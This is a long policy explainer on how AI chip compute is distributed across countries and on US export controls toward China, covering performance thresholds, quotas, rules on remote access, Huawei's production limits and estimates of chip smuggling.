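| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14.2% |

The first row closely matches Epoch AI's "just over 5 percent", which describes ownership at the end of 2025 and counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. The third row is close to Epoch AI's 10 percent by location, although that figure covers 2022 into 2026. ChinaTalk describes the last row as about an eighth, though it is nearer a seventh. The last row is probably the right one for judging what Chinese companies can do with AI, while the third is the right one for judging what Beijing could seize in a crisis.

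The United States has a similar share by location (72 percent) and by ownership (at least 78 percent). Five American companies owned 71 percent at the end of 2025, and CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI together owned about another 7 percent. Nobody has published a good estimate by user. If Chinese companies rented all of ChinaTalk's figure of 1.03 million H100e from American owners, the American share by user would be about 5 percentage points lower than its share by ownership.

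The difference is much larger for the UAE. When Stargate UAE is finished, its 2.5 million H100e will count toward the UAE's total by location, but toward the US total by owner or user, because Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate venture as the owner and OpenAI as the user. The rest of the campus is harder to assign. The Emirati company G42 will build it and operate it with several American companies. Epoch AI lists both G42 and American companies as users but doesn't say how much each will get.

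Some chips don't fit any of these categories well. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. Beijing had let some H200s in but hadn't approved large-scale imports. For now, nobody can use the stored chips for AI. An H200 counts as one H100e, so including or excluding Hong Kong could change ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China by a third.

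### Mostly private property

Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 percent of the world's AI compute. Their share was 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone has about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total and more than four times what Chinese companies officially own. Almost 4 million of that comes from its own TPUs.

Most of the chips counted as American therefore belong to a few companies. Within the law, those companies decide what to run on the chips and whom to rent them to. The count doesn't measure how much of that compute the US government could use, or how quickly.

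Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership, not use, so it also leaves out some of the most important users. Most leading AI developers don't own the chips they train and run their models on. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using more compute than all Chinese companies officially owned, but it rents almost all of its compute from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Oracle also rents chips to ByteDance, so a count by owner counts as American some chips that a Chinese company is using.

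## How do export controls use chip performance and chip numbers?

The first US export controls on AI chips, in October 2022, limited how powerful a chip American companies could sell to China. Since then, US officials have also tried to limit how many chips a country can import and who can use them once they are running. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these rules through licenses, which companies have to apply for before they ship controlled chips. BIS usually reviews applications for China with a "presumption of denial", meaning it expects to reject them.

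### Limits on a single chip

The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), the score behind the H100-equivalent. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second × bits per number

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two ordinary operations. If a chip supports several precisions, the highest total processing performance (TPP) counts. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 15,832, and the H20 performs 296 trillion, which gives 2,368.

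Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. The A100 only just met both conditions. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China. They did AI arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100, but Nvidia cut their links to 400 gigabytes a second, so they did not need a license under the rule.

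Slow links were too weak a barrier to keep Chinese companies from training large models, which weakened the case for the link condition. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and made up for the slow links with better software.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimeters. A chip now needs a license if its density reaches the threshold set for its TPP.

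| TPP | Density at which controls begin |
|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | No control |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | 3.2 |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 |
| 4,800 or more | Any density |

The density limit stops a company from getting around the TPP limit by cutting a chip into pieces. If Nvidia split an H100 into four, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, and a buyer could try to rejoin them. But each piece would have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19, far above the density limit.

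| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (gigabytes a second) | License needed under 2022 limits? | Under 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 around the new limits. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 limit. At that TPP, a chip needs a die of about 740 square millimeters to keep its density under 3.2, and current machines can't print dies much larger than 800 square millimeters. The H20 therefore uses as much silicon as an H100 but has 15 percent of its arithmetic speed. But Nvidia could restore the fast links and keep the fast memory because the new test covered neither.

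BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) separately in 2024, with a limit of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter of memory package. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the limit doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor. Nvidia could therefore keep selling H20s with HBM attached, while a Chinese chipmaker couldn't buy the same memory for its own processors.

Performance limits are easy to apply because a chip has the same TPP wherever it goes and an inspector can test it before it ships. The limits also widened the gap between the best chips available in the United States and China. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's B300, the fastest chip available in the United States, had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. It had only 5.16 times the TPP per dollar, which matters more to a buyer with enough money and electricity.

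Their main objection is that they see little historical evidence that a gap created by export controls lasts long. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but the technology still spread to the United States and continental Europe. The comparison probably understates how hard chips are to copy, since advanced chips depend on a single supplier, ASML, in a way that no 18th-century loom did. But the controls do give China a strong reason to try to copy them.

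A limit on each chip's performance also does not restrict how many chips a country can import. China legally imported about 1.5 million H20s, all under the performance limit.

### A chip allowance for every country

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which put most of the world under a chip quota. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule aimed to keep adversaries from getting what they needed to train advanced AI, and to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries.

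The Framework divided countries into three tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and close allies such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Brazil, Switzerland and the UAE.

Each middle-tier country got a quota of 790 million TPP for a set period, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A country could double its quota by giving the US government certain assurances. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the basic quota was enough for about 49,900 H100s. It was enough for only about 14,600 B300s, so a country that waited for newer chips would have received fewer of them but the same total TPP. Chips below the performance limits didn't count toward the quota, so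 a country could still have imported any number of H20s.

Allied countries had no quota, but some buyers there had to promise not to move chips out of the allied group or rent them to customers outside it. For orders above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive that promise before the first shipment, according to JD Supra.

The Framework came closer than any other US rule to treating a national chip count as national AI power. India and Iceland would have had the same allowance, although India has more than 3,000 times as many people. Equal allowances make more sense as a limit on training than as a way to share out a useful technology. A country that put its whole basic quota into one 90-day training run, at 40 percent utilization, would have reached about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just under a third of what xAI used for Grok 4. A fixed quota would have fallen further behind each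 year as the largest training runs grew.

Some countries' plans far exceeded the quota. Stargate UAE alone should have 2.5 million H100e when it is finished, about 50 times the UAE's basic quota. Data center operators that met American security conditions could apply for a separate authorization, so the project might still have gone ahead, but only with Washington's approval. Whether requiring that approval was the Framework's main benefit or its main fault depends on how much control one thinks Washington should have over other countries' data centers.

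The Trump administration thought the Framework was too demanding for friendly countries. The Commerce Department called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and, according to Kharon, complained that it had downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. A country that had reached its chip limit would also have had a reason to buy from Huawei, although Huawei made only about 800,000 chips in 2025 and China wanted most of them.

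The quotas never took effect. Exporters didn't have to comply with most of the Framework until May 15, 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, but on May 13 Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) examined whether the Congressional Review Act applied to that announcement.

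The formal rescission took another 18 months. BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, then withdrew it on March 13, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports. The Framework's quotas remained in the regulations, unenforced, until November.

### The H20 and the H200

While the Framework was lapsing, the administration changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license. The order also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, which the published limits did not cover. In July the administration said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much faster H200 to approved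 customers, with 25 percent going to the government.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review on January 15, 2026, for applications to export chips to China and Macau if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. The B300 exceeds both limits. Including memory improved the rules, because the H20 had gained a lot from memory that they didn't previously count.

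BIS also limited quantity. Exports of a chip model to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount delivered to American customers since the model went on sale. The regulation measures both amounts in TPP, but because it compares chips of the same model, this is the same as counting chips.

That limit takes no account of newer chips, so it is less generous to China than it sounds. Suppose American customers have received 1 million H200s and 3 million B300s. Nvidia could sell China 500,000 H200s, half the American number, but those chips would have only about 4.5 percent of the computing power of the American chips. China's allowance stops growing when American customers stop buying H200s. But each qualifying chip has its own allowance, so AMD's sales don't reduce Nvidia's allowance.

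An applicant has to meet several other conditions:

- The sale must not delay any American order for advanced chips or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- A laboratory based in the United States, with no stake in the deal, must test a sample from each shipment on American soil.
- The buyer must screen its customers, and the application must name any intended remote users from China and seven other places.
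- No military or military intelligence user may have the chips or remote access to them.

The testing condition means that chips packaged in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. The supply condition is harder to check. It mentions foundry capacity but not memory or packaging, the main bottlenecks in 2025. Two H200s need about as much HBM as one B300, and the B300 has 1.7 times their combined TPP. If memory is scarce, making H200s for China could reduce the supply of B300s for American customers even when the foundry has spare capacity. The ban on delaying American orders should cover this in principle, but BIS would need to know what Nvidia could have made instead.

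BIS presents the conditions as a way to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This assumes that it is acceptable for China to have quite good chips as long as America has more and better ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change cuts the gap between the best American chips and the best exportable ones from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold, and the gap per dollar from 5.16-fold to 2.57-fold. They consider the H200 only slightly better than Huawei's 910C. But Huawei can't make nearly as many chips as Nvidia, so they think H200 sales could still help China build and run large models.

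BIS can still deny a license after case-by-case review, and China can refuse the chips even when BIS approves. The rule alone therefore doesn't establish whether the H200s reached Chinese users.

### Capping China's total, or its best chip

In December 2025, John Moolenaar, the chair of the House China committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and proposed a moving threshold that would hold China's total AI compute to 10 percent of America's. He warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", meaning that China could build up a great deal of computing power from chips that were individually weak enough to export. According to ChinaTalk, the proposal accounted for memory and network bandwidth as well as arithmetic.

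Whether China is under the cap depends on chip counts that nobody knows well. If the United States had 72 percent of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, a 10 percent cap would have been 1.44 million. By ChinaTalk's estimates, China had 1.37 million H100e from legal imports and Chinese-made chips, just under the cap. Including smuggled chips raises the total to 1.82 million, and also including chips rented abroad raises it to 2.84 million, about double the cap, so officials could have used the same data to justify either more exports or none.

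Washington also controls only part of China's chip supply. It can stop Nvidia's sales, but if Huawei and other Chinese companies made enough chips to pass the 10 percent cap by themselves, it could only cut smuggling and remote access. The cap would also rise as American companies bought more chips, so it would preserve a ratio without holding China to a fixed level of capability. That is reasonable if the contest is over who can run more AI across the economy or the military, but it does less to stop a country from training a dangerous model that needs only a fixed amount of compute.

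Moolenaar's SCALE Act, introduced in 2026, dropped the 10 percent cap. It would allow exports only of chips with up to 110 percent of the performance of the best chips China can make at scale. ChinaTalk prefers this approach because China's best chips are easier to observe than its total compute, and because it thinks the quality of those chips matters more than total compute for building the most powerful model.

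The limit would depend heavily on which Chinese chip is used. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, so 110 percent would be 8,800. The older 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 H100s, which would put the limit near 14,000. But TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processor dies, so it may not count as a chip China can make. The H200's TPP would exceed the limit in either case, while the H20's would be well within it.

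Chinese factories can't make as many chips as Chinese companies want, so even an imported chip that is only as good as a Chinese one adds to China's total computing power. This weakens the argument for the 110 percent limit, which is that China gains little from a chip only slightly better than its own, while Nvidia keeps some of the market and Huawei loses customers. A million chips at the 8,800 limit would supply about 556,000 H100e, more than all of China's legal imports in ChinaTalk's estimate. Each improvement in Huawei's chips would also raise the limit and let in better American chips.

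The SCALE Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Moolenaar or another member would then have to introduce it again.

### Chips in other countries' data centers

Chinese companies that couldn't buy B200 chips could still rent remote access to them. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The Diffusion Framework partly closed this gap through its controls on AI models. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* argues that rescinding the Framework reopened it.

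One customer was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that ByteDance used the chips in a Norwegian data center belonging to the British company Nscale. Nscale's contract was with ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary, Spring, which supplied 73 percent of Nscale's 2025 revenue. Nscale's filings for an American stock listing didn't mention ByteDance directly. In Southeast Asia, Megaspeed built data centers with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

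BIS addressed purchases first, with guidance on May 31, 2026 that exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer is. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) notes that this requirement dated from November 2023 and that dropping the Framework hadn't changed it. Quartz (2026) connects the guidance to questions about whether Chinese AI companies had been able to buy chips through their operations in countries such as Malaysia. But a Chinese company could still avoid buying chips by renting them from a foreign owner.

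The rule on renting, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 220 B300s. Nscale's 2,000 B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, total about 72 million TPP, six times the threshold.

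The 12 million TPP can be in one data center or spread across several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a unit. The rule also applies if an owner starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already provide this much compute to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until January 19.

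BIS also added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries. American companies and their subsidiaries don't need this license, but exporters have to report the shipments. Oracle could therefore expand in Malaysia without one, but it would still appear to need a license under the data center rule if it knew the new chips would serve ByteDance.

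The same rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Framework, including the country quotas. It also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foundries such as TSMC.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to align protection against remote use with the controls on shipping chips. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. BIS also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted until the White House forced it to publish the rule.

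The case for the rule is that what a company can do with AI depends on the compute it can use, and a B200 performs the same whether it is in Norway or Shanghai. A control that applies only to chips entering China misses the compute Chinese companies use abroad, which was probably the largest part of China's total. However, the US government can order access to rented chips cut off in a crisis, while it can't recover chips already in China. Some rented access may therefore be worth tolerating if the alternative is smuggled chips or faster growth at Huawei.

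As Johnson quotes it, the rule is meant to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips "to train advanced SI models". The threshold is very low for that purpose. A cluster of 760 H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent utilization would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half a percent of the compute used to train Grok 4. A threshold this low also restricts a lot of ordinary inference, though the rule exempts commercial recommenders, apparently systems like the one that chooses videos on TikTok.

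The rule is also easiest to avoid for inference. A large training run needs closely linked chips, so it would almost certainly exceed the threshold. But a company answering users' requests could stay under it by renting 700 H100s in each of two unlinked data centers. This would be tedious on a large scale, because Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate data centers to keep all of the roughly 1 million H100e that ChinaTalk thinks they rent abroad.

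Enforcement depends on knowing who the customer is. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that chip controls rely on someone being able to check how buyers use the chips after a sale, spot shipments diverted through third countries and block access through the cloud, but provide no way to do any of this. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer uses and for how long. However, each company sees only its own records, and a customer can split its work among several providers or rent through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name, as ByteDance did with Spring.

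Engineers have proposed chips that would count their own operations and stop at a licensed limit. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these chips, and another four years to get enough of them into use. Until then, BIS has to rely mostly on what exporters and data centers find out about their customers.

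## Have export controls limited China's computing power?

Chinese companies can get AI chips from Chinese factories, from smugglers or through licensed imports. US export controls have sharply limited what the factories can make, mainly by cutting off high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They have been much less effective against smuggling. The US now licenses sales of the H200 to China, but the Chinese government limits them more tightly than the US does.

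### Huawei's memory shortage

The three companies that make HBM in quantity can no longer sell it to Chinese chipmakers. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce it in volume and is about two generations behind. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), points out that Beijing asked Washington in trade talks to relax the HBM controls, but didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This is good evidence that the shortage was in HBM.

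Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the memory it can get.

| Source of memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from CXMT | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

Only half of the chips have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and about two-thirds of those depend on foreign supplies. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output would fall from about 880,000 H100 equivalents to about 500,000.

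Chinese buyers stockpiled HBM before US export controls on it, announced on December 2, 2024, took full effect on December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million stacks in all, enough for about 1.6 million Huawei 910C chips at eight stacks each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026.

Some HBM also arrived after the deadline. SemiAnalysis alleges that two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, shipped it to China attached to processors that didn't work. Epoch AI estimates the smuggled volume from unusual jumps in the distributors' revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

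In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei couldn't make even 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They were roughly right about chips with HBM, but Huawei doubled its total by also making chips with slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered this option and thought it unsuitable for leading models. Huawei reduced the disadvantage of the slower memory by reserving those chips for reading prompts.

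### What SMIC can make without EUV

SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processor dies, can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. It uses older deep ultraviolet machines, which need several passes to print the finest patterns. Each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold advantage through 2030.

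Huawei has adapted to SMIC's higher defect rate by making its dies smaller. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and the 950 has two of about 400. If SMIC has 0.3 defects per square centimeter, then by the simple yield formula about 14 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with 30 percent of the smaller ones. A wafer also has room for more of the smaller dies, so SMIC would get about 43 good small dies from each wafer, compared with 11 good large ones.

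At that yield, making the roughly 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 50,000 wafers, or 4,200 a month. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's advanced capacity will reach 60,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, a figure they call conservative. Huawei would need about 7 percent of that capacity. Even if actual capacity is half that estimate, SMIC could make far more dies than Huawei has memory for.

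Patel and colleagues are much more optimistic about China's supply of processor dies than about its supply of memory. They calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM, but only 250,000 to 300,000 with CXMT's HBM alone. They expect that CXMT could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year once it converts enough of its ordinary memory lines to HBM, but how quickly it can do that depends partly on equipment.

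Controls on chipmaking equipment have had gaps. Japan and the Netherlands often match new American restrictions six months late or not at all, and Chinese companies place rush orders in the meantime. Some ASML machines that can make 7-nanometer chips remain legal to sell to China. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024.

### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

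Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 overstates Chinese manufacturing because TSMC made many of the dies. Huawei had been on a US trade blacklist since 2019. According to Epoch AI, it got around the restrictions by buying about $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers through a shell company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies.

SemiAnalysis's production figures for those two years, 507,000 and 805,000 chips, imply that Huawei used roughly 2 million dies in finished products. TSMC had therefore supplied enough dies for everything Huawei shipped, even if a fifth were lost in packaging, though some of the chips contained SMIC dies.

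Huawei obtained the TSMC dies because of a single failure to identify a customer. If it put them all into 910Cs and lost a fifth in packaging, they would provide about 930,000 H100e, which is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the finished chips smuggled into China through 2025.

Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still using shell companies in 2025 to get network switches and server processors from TSMC, but their report doesn't include proof. If they are right, this also left more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips.

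### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI modeled how many chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It assumed that CXMT would raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei's share of CXMT's production would fall from 75 to 65 percent as other Chinese chip designers competed for supply. A smaller company, XMC, would make a tenth as much as CXMT and supply all of it to Huawei. Chips would be finished five months after the memory wafers.

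In the model, Huawei's 2028 output is about 1 million H100 equivalents, or 1 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI explains the gap by multiplying two ratios.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total computing power | About 200-fold | About 100-fold |

China's memory shortage eases a lot in this forecast, but Nvidia's chips improve so quickly that Huawei closes little of the gap. The gap is smaller when measured by memory bandwidth, with Huawei's output reaching 3.2 percent of Nvidia's in 2028.

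The forecast probably understates what Huawei can make with Chinese parts, because it leaves out chips like the 950PR that don't use HBM. In 2026 those chips have about three times the combined computing power of the ones with Chinese HBM. Including them raises Huawei's output from Chinese memory to about 2 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's plans that it will keep using slower memory through 2029, though a continuing shortage could change those plans. But a packaging problem could keep output below the forecast even if CXMT delivers the memory.

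Smuggled HBM could raise the total further. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, which would cost more than $40 billion, it would make about 11 million H100e. That is still only 11 percent of Nvidia's output, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

Epoch AI's scenario for 2030 is much rougher. It assumes that China will be able to process 2 million memory wafers a month and will use 30 percent of them for HBM. Other estimates of that capacity are about 1.4 million wafers. The scenario also relies on a guess about the performance of Huawei's Ascend 980, which has no published specifications. Under these assumptions, Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100e a year, at most 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

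That would leave China far behind the United States, but Huawei would still make 60 to 90 percent as much computing power in one year as the whole world had at the end of 2025.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack two layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans to use the technique in an Ascend chip in 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack processor dies in 2028, on a much denser TSMC process.

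### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways, from the chips that went missing outside China and from the chips on sale inside it.

The first method starts with allegations in indictments and news reports. They cover about 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for almost 90 percent of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company, though in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million of servers reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that rented chips to Chinese customers. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

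Epoch AI discounts the allegations for possible errors and then allows for smuggling that nobody has noticed. A simplified version is:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that is accurate ÷ share of smuggling detected

Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro total, half of the Megaspeed total and all the smaller cases leaves about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median assumptions are that 80 percent of what is reported is accurate and that 25 percent of smuggling comes to light:

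190,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

This is close to the 530,000 that Epoch AI gets from its full simulation. The same calculation gives 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 percent and 190,000 at 80 percent. Almost all the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. These crimes may be poor comparisons for chip smuggling, but there are no obviously better ones.

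The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, based on earlier work by CNAS, and annual sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. It then raised the total to include buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e.

Combining the two methods gives a median of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are so wide that they would probably overlap anyway, and because some of the same cases appear in both.

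ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is lower mostly because ChinaTalk assumes that a smaller share of smuggled chips are Blackwells. Epoch AI's estimate includes only about a quarter more chips, but almost 50% more computing power.

Shipments that investigators can trace individually are tiny by comparison. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Malaysian customs seized 72 AI servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). Each figure is about half a percent of the value of the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its total almost certainly understates the trade because it includes only chips named in the available documents.

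### Trade records and the 1.5-gigawatt estimate

China recorded roughly $3 billion of server trade with Malaysia that Malaysia didn't record, which provides a separate check on Epoch AI's estimate. If that money bought the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 170,000 H100e, or a quarter of Epoch AI's median.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, finds a larger mismatch between Chinese and Taiwanese trade records. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Much of this has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so an ordinary server that legally travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia creates the same mismatch as a smuggled one.

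The price per machine is better evidence. Shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far too much for ordinary servers but about right for a server with eight advanced AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If the mix of chips matched Supermicro's, that would buy about 620,000 H100 equivalents, nearly as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for all earlier smuggling. The true figure could be lower, because the trade category includes ordinary servers and some machines may contain H200s that the United States had licensed.

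SemiAnalysis's broadest claim is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At OpenAI's ratio of computing power to electricity at the end of 2025, that would be about 1.3 million H100e, near the top of Epoch AI's range. The two estimates may well be compatible, since SemiAnalysis's figure appears to include 2026. But that figure relies partly on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to clients, so outsiders can't check it properly.

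On December 3, 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) says he blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers and they sell finished machines to data centers.

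Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want them to look inside some boxes. The admission is credible because it hurts Nvidia, but it does little to help choose between the figures of 290,000 and 1.6 million.

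Enforcement may be tightening. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Stopping these shipments would close the main suspected route but also cut off many legitimate customers.

### Checking where a chip is

Huang also told senators that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips and detect smuggling. One possible way to check a chip's location is to send it a message from a trusted server and time the reply. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 500 kilometers away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a reply that fast means the chip isn't in mainland China.

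The owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so cheating on the timing only makes the chip look farther away. The weak point is proving which chip replied. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, and a smuggler who extracts the key could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, and an inspector would then know that it had stopped replying, but not whether someone had moved it, switched it off or thrown it away.

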